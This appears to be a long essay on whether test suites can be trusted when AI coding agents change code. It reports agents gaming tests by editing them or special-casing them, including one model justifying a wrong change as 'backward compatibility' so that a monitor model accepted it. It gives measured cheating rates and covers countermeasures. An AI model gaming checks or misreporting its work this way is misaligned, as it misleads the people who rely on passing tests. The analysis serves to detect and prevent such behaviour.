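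When the code and a test disagree, someone needs a source other than the code to decide which is right. The calendar shows that 2000 was a leap year, so the agent on the booking site was right to change a test that expected otherwise. The delivery company's price list gives a fee of 7 for a parcel of 20.5, so an agent that changes the expected fee to 6 is wrong. The same question arises about the tests that changed during the port of Bun.

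A reviewer can also run the edited test on the code from before the task. The edited leap-year test fails on the old code, as it should, because that code was wrong about the year 2000. The edited fee test passes on the old code, although the task was to change that code's behaviour, so the agent has removed the check.

Special cases in code need the same judgment. The leap-year rule for century years and the false leap year that a program needs to match Excel's dates both have a reason outside the test suite. Nothing in the price list justifies a special case for parcels of exactly 20.5.

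Reviewers also have to look beyond the test files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts changes to any material that decides correctness, including saved outputs that tests compare against. It also shows that a strict rule can flag a harmless change. An agent working on Django acknowledged an instruction about modifying tests, then created a new test file to reproduce the bug. This may have broken the instruction, but it didn't weaken any existing check. *FrogNano* treats weakening an existing test as reward hacking, but merely reports a new test that can never fail.

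An agent may also give a plausible reason for the wrong change. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to make Django use the new names of two database settings, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the old name and described this as backward compatibility. A second model, checking for cheating, accepted the explanation.

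### How well the safeguards work

Read-only tests prevent the simplest shortcut, which is editing the tests. A team can enforce this by restoring the original test files before the final run. When Zhong and colleagues did so, agents solved normal tasks about as well as before, and Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, passed far fewer impossible ones. Read-only tests don't prevent special-casing. They also stop an agent from correcting an outdated test, so a person has to correct it or give the agent permission to.

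**Held-out tests** catch special-casing. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also solved fewer of the normal ones because they had lost useful feedback. Hiding only some of the tests avoids most of that loss. A few hidden tests are enough to expose a table of memorised answers, but they are much less likely to expose a fault that affects few inputs. If a fault affects 5% of inputs, ten random held-out tests will all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Tests that combine features, like those of Zhao and colleagues, should do better on large programs. A test is no longer held out once the agent is shown its failures.

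Expanding the visible test suite is a less dependable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

**Separate review of test changes** has the least direct evidence, because none of the three experiments had people approve changes to tests. Zhong and colleagues tried using models as reviewers, and these caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks in real codebases. Gabor and colleagues cite a check by METR in which a model missed about one case in six. Requiring a person to approve any change to an existing test still seems worthwhile, since such changes are usually short and easy to separate from the rest. It would do little about special-casing, which is in the program's own code.

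**An instruction to stop and report a faulty test** takes almost no effort to add, but its effect varied widely between models and tasks. Zhong and colleagues tried stricter wording, and separately gave agents a phrase they could submit to end the task and call for a person. The table shows how often each model passed impossible tasks without and with each measure. The rates in the last two rows come from *Reward Hacking*.

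| Measure | Tasks | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | Repair tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions | Repair tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to end the task | Repair tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to end the task | Repair tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Warning against hacks | Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
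| Warning against hacks | Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

On repair tasks, giving OpenAI's models a way to finish without passing the tests worked much better than telling GPT-5 more firmly not to cheat. This may be partly because the loop otherwise ends only when the tests pass or the attempts run out. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, for which read-only tests worked well, so a team that doesn't know which measure works on its agent should use both. It should also hide some tests from the agent, because neither measure reliably stops it from special-casing the tests it can see.

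### What would show that the behaviour has become rare

The most useful evidence would be a random sample of real coding sessions from several companies, with people checking every change to an existing test and every suspicious special case in the code against what the user had asked for. If they checked 3,000 sessions and found no violations, the true rate would very probably be below 0.1%. If a model that caught only half of violations did the checking and found none, that limit would be 0.2%.

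The study would have to count sessions, or at least tasks, rather than single model responses (completions). Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But a long session can contain hundreds of completions. If every session had 500 completions and no session had more than one violation, a rate of 0.01% of completions would mean 5% of sessions.

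A study of these shortcuts would also have to report separately on sessions in which a test kept failing, since an agent that passes on its first attempt doesn't need a shortcut. Gabor and colleagues saw fewer shortcuts from newer Claude models, but warn that because the set of problems was fixed, the newer models could just be taking shortcuts on harder tasks instead. The sample should therefore also include sessions that end in failure or with a request for help.

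Companies could also plant a few contradictory tests in everyday work, with nothing to mark them as an experiment, and record how often the agent reported them. If agents reported nearly all of them, even as the tasks got harder, a team would have good reason to treat a passing suite as a sign that the agent had tried to do the work, though the suite would still miss some faults by accident.

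## Can agents write the tests that are missing?

A team with a thin test suite could have an agent write more tests before giving it any other work. If those tests were as good as the ones a careful team builds up over years, a thin suite would only delay delegating other work to agents, not limit it. Andrew Ng, who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, is fairly optimistic about this in *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*. He never took up test-driven development (writing the tests before the code) because it was too much work, but he finds AI "quite good at writing tests". He would have agents focus on testing code that other code depends on, where a fault may surface only months later. He rarely tests web pages extensively, since anyone can see when a page looks wrong.

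### One misunderstanding in two places

The main obstacle is that an agent writes its tests and its code from the same understanding of the task. If it overlooked the delivery company's rule about started units, it would calculate a fee of 6 for a parcel of 20.5 and might well write `assert fee(20.5) == 6`. That test would pass, and coverage might rise, but the test would fail once someone corrected the function.

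The choice of test data can hide a mistake too. Some file formats store bits that a program has to read from last to first. Here an agent has missed that:

```python
def read_number(bits):
    return int(bits, 2)    # should be int(bits[::-1], 2)

assert read_number("0110") == 6
```

The function turns a string of binary digits into a number, and `[::-1]` would reverse the string first. But the test uses 0110, which is the same in both directions, so it passes with or without `[::-1]`. The string 0010 could expose the mistake, because the right answer is 4 and the function returns 2. Only 16 of the 256 eight-bit strings are symmetric, so even a random choice would usually avoid them.

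A better input isn't always enough, though. An agent that reads the bits forwards by mistake will write 2 as the expected value for the string 0010, and that test will pass as well. A round-trip test, which encodes a value, decodes it and checks that it comes back unchanged, also passes if the encoder has the same mistake.

### Telling agents how to test

Agents repeatedly made this mistake with reversed bits in an experiment that a programmer published in September 2026. The programmer wanted to know whether instructions about testing would make agents' code more correct. The agents (Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol) had to implement Zstd, a compression format with a public specification, in the programming language Rust.

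There were 26 versions of the prompt. One contained nothing about testing. Most of the others named a technique or tool, such as test-driven development, fuzzing (running a program on random inputs) or Lean 4, which checks mathematical proofs. In four more conditions, the agents had a skill, a document of instructions they could open while working. The programmer ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort, about 4,800 runs in total, and counted how many of the finished programs passed every hidden test.

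No condition did dramatically better than the rest, and the differences were small enough that the exact ranking means little. Agents with no testing instructions performed well above average, as did agents told to "make no mistakes", a condition included as a joke. Test-driven development came out below average, as the programmer had predicted with 55% confidence.

The named techniques helped so little mainly because agents barely used them. They wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token example of whatever the prompt had asked for. In the 160 runs with differential testing, which compares the outputs of two programs, agents never produced two complete implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they had usually written the same bug into both versions. With QuickCheck, a library that tests general properties on random inputs, agents checked only one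 property in 63 of 160 runs. Agents using the proof tool Verus sometimes proved statements that assumed their own conclusions.

How well fuzzing works depends on how the random inputs are generated. A compressed file has a strict internal structure, so a decoder rejects almost any string of random bytes before reaching the difficult code. Most agents sent random bytes anyway. In 10 of the 160 runs, the agent generated random inputs with the right structure, and 5 of those runs found real bugs.

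Test-driven development did change how the agents worked. In 67 of 160 runs, they had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, compared with none of the 160 runs without testing instructions. They also wrote about twice as many tests. But they were more likely to get one Zstd feature wrong. Zstd can split data into four streams and store a table of where each one begins. The agents often tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still produce the right output.

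One possible reason is that whoever writes tests before the code exists knows less about which parts will be hard. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents using Verus also wrote weak tests of the four streams, and Verus doesn't require writing tests first. Agents told to use Rust's ordinary test framework doubled their number of tests at medium effort, but their programs were no more correct.

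Agents asked to audit their finished code did about as well overall as agents with no instructions. In 151 of 160 runs, they reported a problem and changed something, but they often repeated their original mistake in the audit. A separate agent did the audit in 42 runs, and those runs went worse, perhaps because agents sought a second opinion when they were already struggling.

The programmer wrote the best-scoring skill in a couple of minutes. It told agents to list likely mistakes, prefer asymmetric examples, generate random inputs that reach interesting code, and work out risky results again in a fresh session without looking at the program. Agents almost never did the last step. In one run, the agent listed the reversed bits as a risk, worked out the answer a second time, and audited the code, but it still got the order wrong and tested it with a symmetric input, which is the same in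 either order.

These results come from one format and one model, and they measure whether the agents' programs were correct, not whether their tests would catch bugs in someone else's code. Each agent also worked from a single prompt. In the programmer's experience, agents test much better once a person has set up a reasonable structure, or has looked at the first results and added a few sentences of instruction. That takes someone who knows what good tests look like, so it helps less if a team hoped to delegate the testing too.

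### Tests written from a manual

A team can try to keep tests and code from sharing the same mistakes by having some agents write the tests from documentation, before any code exists, and others write the code. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) did this with ten standard Linux utilities. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 turned each utility's manual into a checklist and a set of tests. Other agents, which were not allowed to run or read the original program, designed a new version, wrote it in C and audited it against the manual.

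One of the utilities was `less`, which displays text a page at a time. The new version passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests even though eleven of its command-line options did nothing. The program read and stored each option but never used it. Several needed line-by-line scrolling, which the design document had called for but no agent had built, and four rounds of auditing missed this.

Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option. An agent could write a similar test for the fee function if it added a `round_up` setting, ignored it in the calculation, and tested it at a weight of 30, where rounding makes no difference. The test would run every line and compare an exact number, but it would pass even though the setting had no effect.

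The new version of `make`, which builds software from its source files, did worse. It passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, including the database PostgreSQL. Fixing the gaps took about another week. These builds were good tests because nobody had to work out an expected answer from the manual.

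Human-written tests missed things too. The search tool `grep` was missing an option, and neither the agents' tests nor the original project's test suite detected the omission. An inherited suite can have the same gaps as a generated one, so it is an imperfect standard for judging generated tests.

The agents did much better when a tool could detect failures. To find security faults, they read the code for suspicious operations, built inputs to reach them, and ran the program under tools that report misuse of memory. In `less`, one tool reported more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory. After the agents had fixed the faults they found, the researchers fuzzed the finished programs. These were typically as reliable as the human-written versions, and often more so, although they were more likely to hang. But this fuzzing looks only for crashes and hangs, so it would miss eleven options that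 do nothing.

### Telling right patches from wrong ones

Lu and colleagues measured more directly whether agents' tests can be used to judge someone else's code. In October 2026 they had agents write tests for the 619 issues in their collection, then ran the tests on an average of about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones per issue.

Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most wrong patches, 88.57%, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was more even, rejecting 74.12% of wrong patches and accepting 76.47% of correct ones. By the formula for false passes, if an agent gets 30% of its changes wrong, the two sets of tests would give these results:

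| Tests written by | Changes that pass, per 1,000 | Wrong ones among them | Share wrong | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 386 | 34 | 8.9% | 349 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 613 | 78 | 12.7% | 165 |

Both sets of tests are far better than none. Without tests, 30% of the accepted changes would be wrong. A change that passes Sol's tests is more likely to be correct, but those tests also reject half of the correct changes.

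Lu and colleagues also counted the issues on which a set of tests made no mistakes, meaning that the tests failed on the original code, passed on the developers' fix, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. Sol did best, meeting this standard on 9.21% of issues. The standard is harsh, since one error among more than 130 patches is enough to fail, but a team that merges changes without reading them would want something close to it.

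For example, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed more than one address. Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, as it should. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue described neither behaviour, so a person writing tests from it would also have had to guess or ask.

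Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the official tests, although the researchers had already removed issues whose official tests seemed weak or too specific. They also removed issues that a panel of agents consistently reproduced, so the results are probably worse than agents would achieve in everyday work.

Agents may get better at writing tests fairly quickly. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test writing, chosen by how well the tests separated correct from wrong patches. The share of issues on which the model made no mistakes rose from 1.29% to 3.88%. It also got better at fixing bugs, solving an average of 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 67.5%.

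### Agents' tests beside people's

People also write poor tests, so two teams of researchers compared agents' tests with human-written ones. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and found signs of agent involvement in 18,375 of them. Within the same project, new tests had much the same structure in both groups. For example, a typical test contained 2.39 assertions if an agent had been involved and 2.36 if not.

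Milanese and colleagues found that 6.4% of agents' tests had no assertion or similar check, compared with 10.6% of people's. Part of that difference may come from people more often putting their checks in shared helper code, which the researchers did not count. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests covered 44.5% of the lines in the classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for people's. However, only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

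The difference was clearer in how tests were maintained. For changes of the same size, pull requests involving agents were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add tests, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify existing ones and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete them. A suite maintained this way will tend to grow and to keep tests that no longer matter. Milanese and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. Those tests produce no failure messages, so an agent that works from such messages has no reason to open them.

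*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analysed Python tests from a collection of 204,673 files without running them. It classed 85.37% of agents' assertions and 88.1% of people's as strong, meaning roughly that they checked a specific value or error. Agents tried a wider variety of awkward inputs, such as zero and empty lists, scoring 0.62 for variety against people's 0.32. Their tests also contained more code that can make results vary from run to run, such as random numbers and file access.

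These figures are not very reliable. The analysis could not detect pytest's assertions, and found assertions in only 1,730 of 24,941 human-written files. It also reported that neither people nor agents tested negative numbers. That result is almost certainly a search error, because Jhanglani and colleagues searched for −1 as a single constant, while Python's parser represents it as a minus sign applied to 1.

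Together, the two comparisons make it less likely that agents' tests are conspicuously bad by the standards of open-source projects, where people had reviewed and merged the Java tests. But neither comparison measured how many faults the tests catch, and they can't rule out wrong expected answers. A test asserting that `fee(20.5)` equals 6 would count as having a check in the first comparison and as having a strong assertion in the second, even if 6 is the wrong answer.

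### Tests aimed at surviving mutants

The strongest case for generated tests comes from Meta, which has agents write tests for faults that the existing suite is known to miss. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes a system called ACH that starts from a plain-language description of a concern, such as a past privacy bug. A language model plants a similar fault in a piece of code. If the existing tests still pass, the model writes new ones to catch the fault. ACH keeps a new test only if it builds, passes every time on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

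These filters make many of the checks that the agents in the Zstd experiment skipped. The model doesn't have to understand mutation testing, because ordinary software runs the steps and throws away anything that fails. For example, if the planted fault reversed an order, a test with a symmetric input would be thrown away because it would pass on the mutant. ACH got useful results with Llama 3.1, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, but it needed the filters. In 93 of 381 mutants that people inspected, the model had only added a comment describing a fault, without planting one.

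Across 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's apps, ACH produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 covered no additional lines, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 tests for usefulness and accepted 73%, although they thought only 36% of those they rated were relevant to privacy. The Messenger team accepted 90% and the WhatsApp team 56%, a gap Foster and colleagues attribute partly to the teams' different habits. Acceptance shows that engineers wanted the tests in their codebase, but it doesn't show whether the tests later caught any bugs.

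ACH's tests caught about 15% of its mutants (faults planted in the code), compared with 2.4% for an older Meta tool built only to raise coverage. The comparison favours ACH because its tests were written to catch those particular mutants. Most of the mutants still had no test that would catch them.

The larger limitation is the rule that a new test must pass on the original code, which ACH's prompt describes as correct. Given the fee function, ACH could easily supply the missing test at a weight of 21. But it could also record 6 as the fee for 20.5, and it would reject a test that expected 7. Its tests therefore have the same weakness as characterization tests. Meta said in *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) that it still had to work on the oracle problem.

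Its next system, which writes new tests for each risky change, handles that problem by asking the engineer what they intended. Becker and colleagues found that this works better than adding permanent tests and waiting. Permanent tests fail on only about 1% of later changes. When the system first inferred what a change was for and how it might go wrong, it found altered behaviour in 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for tests made by ACH's method.

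Meta (2026) argues that such tests need no maintenance, because nobody keeps them, and that people need to look at one only when it seems to have caught a bug. In InfoQ (2026), Mark Harman, who worked on both systems, says that mutation testing "is finally breaking out into industry", though Google had already been using it for years. If this approach works widely, poor existing test coverage would matter less, because each change would get its own tests.

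However, about four in five of the alarms that reached engineers were false, even after automatic filters had cut the number to review by about 70%. The engineers could dismiss the false ones quickly because they knew what they had meant the code to do. If an agent wrote the change and nobody read it, the person who asked for it may not know whether an alteration was intended. Asking the agent would bring back the original problem, because its answer comes from the same understanding that produced the code.

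### A fair comparison

Researchers could test whether generated tests can replace existing ones by hiding the test suites of mature codebases whose tests are well respected. Agents would write one new suite from the code alone and another from the documentation and the history of past requests. The researchers would then run the original suite and both new ones on the same set of agents' changes, including first attempts, and compare how many wrong changes fail each suite and how many correct ones pass.

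People would have to judge which changes were wrong, because if the inherited tests were the standard, they would catch every wrong change by definition. A study with about 300 wrong changes could usually distinguish a suite that catches 80% of them from one that catches 70%. The changes would need to come from many codebases, since one unusual project could otherwise skew the result.

The wrong changes should include both regressions and new features that do the wrong thing. ACH suggests that agents' tests may already catch regressions nearly as well as inherited suites do, at least when someone checks each test against a planted fault. The rebuilt utilities and the Caddy example give less reason for confidence in agents' tests of new features. The study could also have a different model write some of the suites, to see whether that removes the shared mistakes or whether models trained on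 similar material misread a request in the same way.

The researchers should then keep the suites in use for a year while agents change the code, and record how often a failing test pointed to a real fault and how often the test was out of date. If the generated suites caught as many wrong changes as the inherited ones, rejected no more correct changes and were no harder to keep up to date, a team with few tests could fill the gap with only time and a computing budget. If they matched the inherited suites only at catching regressions, agents could write the tests for a refactor, but someone would still have to write down the expected answers for each new feature.

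## Can the old program stand in for missing tests?

When an agent rewrites or rearranges working code, the existing program can supply the expected outputs. A team with few tests can record those outputs before the agent starts, or run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

### Recording what a program does

A characterization test stores one recorded answer. Michael Feathers described such tests in a book about old code, and *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes his recipe. The programmer writes an assertion that is bound to fail, reads the real result in the failure message, and makes that result the expected one. For the delivery company's fee function, it goes like this:

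```python
assert fee(20.5) == None    # fails, and reports that fee(20.5) is 6.0
assert fee(20.5) == 6.0     # passes, and records the current behaviour
```

The programmer didn't need to know that the price list gives 7 for this parcel. *Quote characterization tests* (2016) quotes Feathers's view that in nearly every legacy system, what the program does matters more than what it should do. In his essay *Characterization Testing*, he describes fixing a bug early in his career and getting complaints from users who had come to depend on the bug. He recommends keeping a test of odd behaviour until someone has established that the behaviour is a bug.

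Convective, a consultancy that modernises old business systems, describes a similar routine for agents in *TDD in the Agent Loop*. The agent first writes characterization tests around the code it is about to change. A person then confirms which of the recorded behaviours are intended before the agent writes a failing test for the new behaviour.

Recorded tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to record. The 201 years from 1900 to 2100 were enough for the leap-year rule, but most functions have more realistic inputs than that. If a fee depends on weight, destination, date and discount, nobody can record every combination. A team that can still run the old program can run it on new inputs at any time.

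### Running two programs on the same inputs

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers by giving several of them the same generated program and investigating any difference in the results. McKeeman noted that the method also suits replacing an old compiler, since the new one has to behave like the old one to avoid upsetting existing customers. Google has used the method to compare two versions of the same program, according to *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han).

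Suppose an agent ports the delivery company's invoicing program to another language. The program reads an order, calculates the fee, stores an invoice in a database and emails the customer. The team would compare the two versions like this:

1. Choose the inputs. The team takes real orders from its records and generates others to reach unusual cases. Settings are inputs too. The first time McKeeman's team varied a compiler's option flags, the first test showed that the compiler couldn't compile its own header files.
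2. Fix the starting state. Both versions get identical copies of the database, the same date and time, and the same random numbers. Otherwise they could differ when neither has a fault.
3. Run both programs, with a time limit in case one never finishes, and with real emails switched off.
4. Compare outputs and side effects. The totals may agree while the new program stores the wrong customer number or sends the email twice.
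5. Shrink each difference to a small case. If an order of 40 parcels gives two different totals, a tool can keep removing parcels as long as the totals still differ, until perhaps one parcel is left. McKeeman's tools cut test programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.
6. Decide which program is wrong. The price list might show that it is the old one. If the two versions only list the parcels in a different order, both may be right.

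The first step, generating test inputs, takes the most skill. McKeeman's team found that files of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so they built progressively better generators. The final ones produced complete, valid programs that printed the values of their variables.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program finishes by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from its variables, so a wrong value in any of them will usually change the output. If a program prints the same checksum when built with two compilers and a different one when built with a third, the third compiler is probably wrong. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid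 program.

Adding Csmith's programs to the test suites of GCC and LLVM, two leading compilers, barely raised coverage, but the programs exposed bugs that the suites had missed.

### What agreement on 10,000 inputs is worth

Suppose the two invoicing programs agree on every order the team tries. Let r be the share of real orders on which they would differ. The chance that N independent orders show no difference is (1 − r)^N. The team can be 95% confident that r is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

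(1 − r)^N = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication.

| Inputs that all agree | Upper bound on the rate of difference | Calls a day, in a service with a million |
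|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So the new program could agree with the old one on 10,000 inputs and still give up to 300 wrong answers a day. To lower that bound to one a day, the team would have to compare three full days of traffic.

The bound also depends on how the team picked the inputs. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. If the team recorded its 10,000 orders during one week in June, those orders could not reveal that the agent left out a surcharge the old program adds in the last two weeks of December. If orders arrive evenly through the year, the port would get 3.8% of them wrong, more than 100 times the supposed upper limit. Repeated orders cause a milder version of the problem. If the 10,000 were 100 different orders sent 100 times each,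 the bound would be closer to 3%.

If an agent sees each difference and edits the port until it matches the old program on all 10,000 orders, those orders are no longer an independent test of the port, just as a held-out test stops being held out once the agent has seen it fail. The bound applies only if the team draws fresh orders after the last edit.

Generated inputs can reach the December surcharge, but they don't occur in the same proportions as real orders, so they can't supply the N in the formula. A careful team would use generated inputs to look for faults and a random sample of a full year's orders to estimate how many remain.

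### The Ladybird port

*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a port that involved an unusually strict comparison with the old program. Kling founded Ladybird, a web browser that is still in development. He used Claude Code and Codex to move the front end of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The front end reads JavaScript, builds a syntax tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling started with the front end partly because test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, covered it well, so existing tests influenced what he ported first even though he had an old program to compare with.

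Kling required the two versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. This is stricter than correctness requires, since two good compilers can store the same value in different places, but it meant that nobody had to judge whether a difference mattered. The old compiler's output could vary between runs because the order in which it handled variable names could change. Ladybird first fixed this by sorting the names and always choosing the lowest-numbered free register (a slot for holding a value).

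The port took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling estimates that doing it by hand would have taken him several months. He found no regressions in 52,898 test262 tests or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He also browsed the web in a lockstep mode that ran both versions on each script, stopped the browser at the first difference, and printed both results. The comparison code checked the syntax trees and the bytecode separately, so if only the bytecode differed, the fault had to be in the final stage.

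Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default in February. The engine often compiles a function's body only when a page first calls the function, and Ladybird's commit log shows that until 1 March the lockstep mode didn't compare the bytecode of those bodies. Much of a typical script is inside functions, so agreement while browsing had been weaker evidence than it seemed. The test suites had run plenty of functions, though, and Kling may have compared their bytecode in some other way before he published the code. A team can look for such gaps by planting a small fault in the new program, as in mutation testing. If the comparison doesn't detect the fault, it probably isn't checking that code.

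Some faults in a port don't change the output. The same log records fixes for two such faults from 25 February. The Rust code could crash if the engine happened to clear unused memory while compiling certain files, and it converted the whole source file again each time it compiled a function, which made large files slow. With either fault, the bytecode could still be identical to the old program's.

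Ladybird's developers removed the comparison code on 19 March because they considered the Rust version thoroughly validated. That month they also deleted about 20,000 lines of the old C++ pipeline, and could then begin to tidy Rust code that had closely imitated the C++. They then had no old version to check later changes against. When they replaced the engine's code for matching text patterns with a new design, they imported test suites from the engines behind Chrome and Safari.

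### GCC as a reference for a new compiler

Carlini's agents were writing a new compiler, so they had no old version to compare it with and used GCC instead. They couldn't compare the two compilers' output for the Linux kernel, because two correct compilers produce different machine code from the same file. So Carlini had each agent compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, then check whether the kernel worked. If it didn't, the agent moved some of the new compiler's files to GCC and tried again. If the new compiler miscompiled one file out of 64, halving the group each time would find it in six builds.

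Halving fails when two files work separately but not together. Suppose the new compiler handles eight files, A to H, and the kernel breaks only when it compiles both C and F. A to D work, and so do E to H, so neither half seems at fault. Carlini used delta debugging, a systematic way of shrinking a failing set, for such cases. Here, the new compiler would keep E to H while the agent added files from the other half. The kernel works with A and B added, but breaks with C and D, or with C alone. The agent then keeps C and shrinks E to H in the same way until only F is left.

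This got the kernel working, but even a program as large as Linux is a narrow test of a compiler. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, cites an early trial in which Carlini's finished compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith, despite scoring well on established test suites. Regehr then tested the compiler with YARPGen, a similar generator that can also predict the right output. Regehr shrank each failure to a few lines and gave it to Codex, with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each generator exposed no more wrong code. By the 3/N rule, the compiler now gets at most 0.0015% of Csmith's programs wrong, down from about 14%.

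That bound applies only to the kind of program Csmith generates. Csmith is designed to generate only valid programs, so it could never have revealed the main fault Zhao and colleagues found, which was that the compiler accepts invalid programs. Regehr expects there are more bugs that only programs outside the generators' range would reveal.

By late March, the count of wrong-code bugs in the compiler built by Carlini's agents had reached 34. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, argues that the compiler wouldn't have had these bugs if the agents had used the test generators Csmith and YARPGen from the start. He considers ordinary test cases weak, even in large numbers, while a generator amounts to a huge collection of tests.

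Codex did well here because Regehr supplied the references and the shrunken failures. In the Zstd experiment, agents asked to do differential testing never built two complete programs to compare. But agents may be getting better at building the tools themselves. An engineer writing in SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* had AI models write a fuzzer for ptxas, part of Nvidia's compiler for its graphics chips, without reading any of the code. Within three days the fuzzer had found 40 programs that ptxas compiled wrongly, and a week later it had found about 80. The engineer had expected a handful after a few weeks, and credits the improvement to a newer model.

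### Differences that are not faults

A comparison can also raise too many alarms. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests XLA, the compiler that prepares AI models to run on its chips. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases, but wrong results still reached production, so the team compared heavily optimised code with simpler versions of the same calculation.

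At first this produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Some random inputs made no sense, such as negative numbers for a step that takes a square root. Some comparisons included memory the program had never filled. Other differences were harmless rounding, since a computer can get slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order. The engineers then generated only valid inputs for each calculation, left the unfilled memory out of the comparison, and made the reference program imitate the chip's approximations. They put as much effort into these corrections as into the fuzzers. The whole system, which also uses agents to find bugs and draft fixes, has led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs.

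Cano and colleagues consider even 5% false alarms fatal, because engineers who spend hours on one soon ignore the rest. But engineers at Meta tolerated a far higher rate when they could dismiss each false alarm within minutes, so the tolerable rate seems to depend mostly on how long a false alarm takes to recognise.

Filtering out harmless differences can hide harmful ones. McKeeman's team printed only a few digits of each decimal number to avoid rounding differences, so they would have missed a fault in the later digits. If the delivery company compared fees only to the nearest whole number, it would miss a parcel fee that was 6 in the old program and 6.40 in the new one.

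Time and randomness are fairly easy to control if both programs can take a fixed clock and the same random numbers. If they can't, the team can blank out dates and random identifiers before comparing the outputs. The team can also run the old program twice on the same inputs, since any difference between those runs is noise.

Concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, is harder to check this way. A fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order may not show up in thousands of runs, and running the comparison can change that order. In early March, Ladybird began to parse scripts in the background while the page did other work. Lockstep mode turned this off, so comparing the two versions never tested the browser as people normally used it.

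### Old faults, new behaviour and shared mistakes

The old fee function charges 6 for a parcel of 20.5, so a faithful port does too, and every comparison passes. If the agent notices the price list and charges 7, the comparison fails, and someone has to decide whether to accept the difference. It's simpler to finish the port first and correct the fee afterwards. Ladybird similarly postponed its cleanup until the two versions matched.

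The old program can still help with the correction if the team can describe how the answers should change. Rounding the extra weight up should not change the fee for any whole-number weight, and should raise the fee for fractional weights over 20 by less than 2. If an agent rounded down by mistake, the new program would charge 5 for the parcel of 20.5, and comparing that with the old program's fee would reveal the error. But a fee of 6.30 would satisfy the rule and still be wrong, so the team also needs some exact answers from the price list.

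Comparison also misses bugs that both programs share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, probably because compilers differ so much internally. In an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, people at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and a substantial number of the errors were correlated. The agents in the Zstd experiment likewise tended to write the same bug into both versions. A second program that an agent writes from the same description is therefore a poor substitute for one that people have used for years.

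### Which tasks have a program to compare with

A different program can also serve as the reference. In July 2026, Ladybird's developers needed expected answers for text editing, so they ran a very large editing test in other browsers and recorded the resulting page contents and cursor positions. Random editing sequences then exposed several differences and a crash in Ladybird.

| Task | Program to compare with | What the comparison leaves open |
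|---|---|---|
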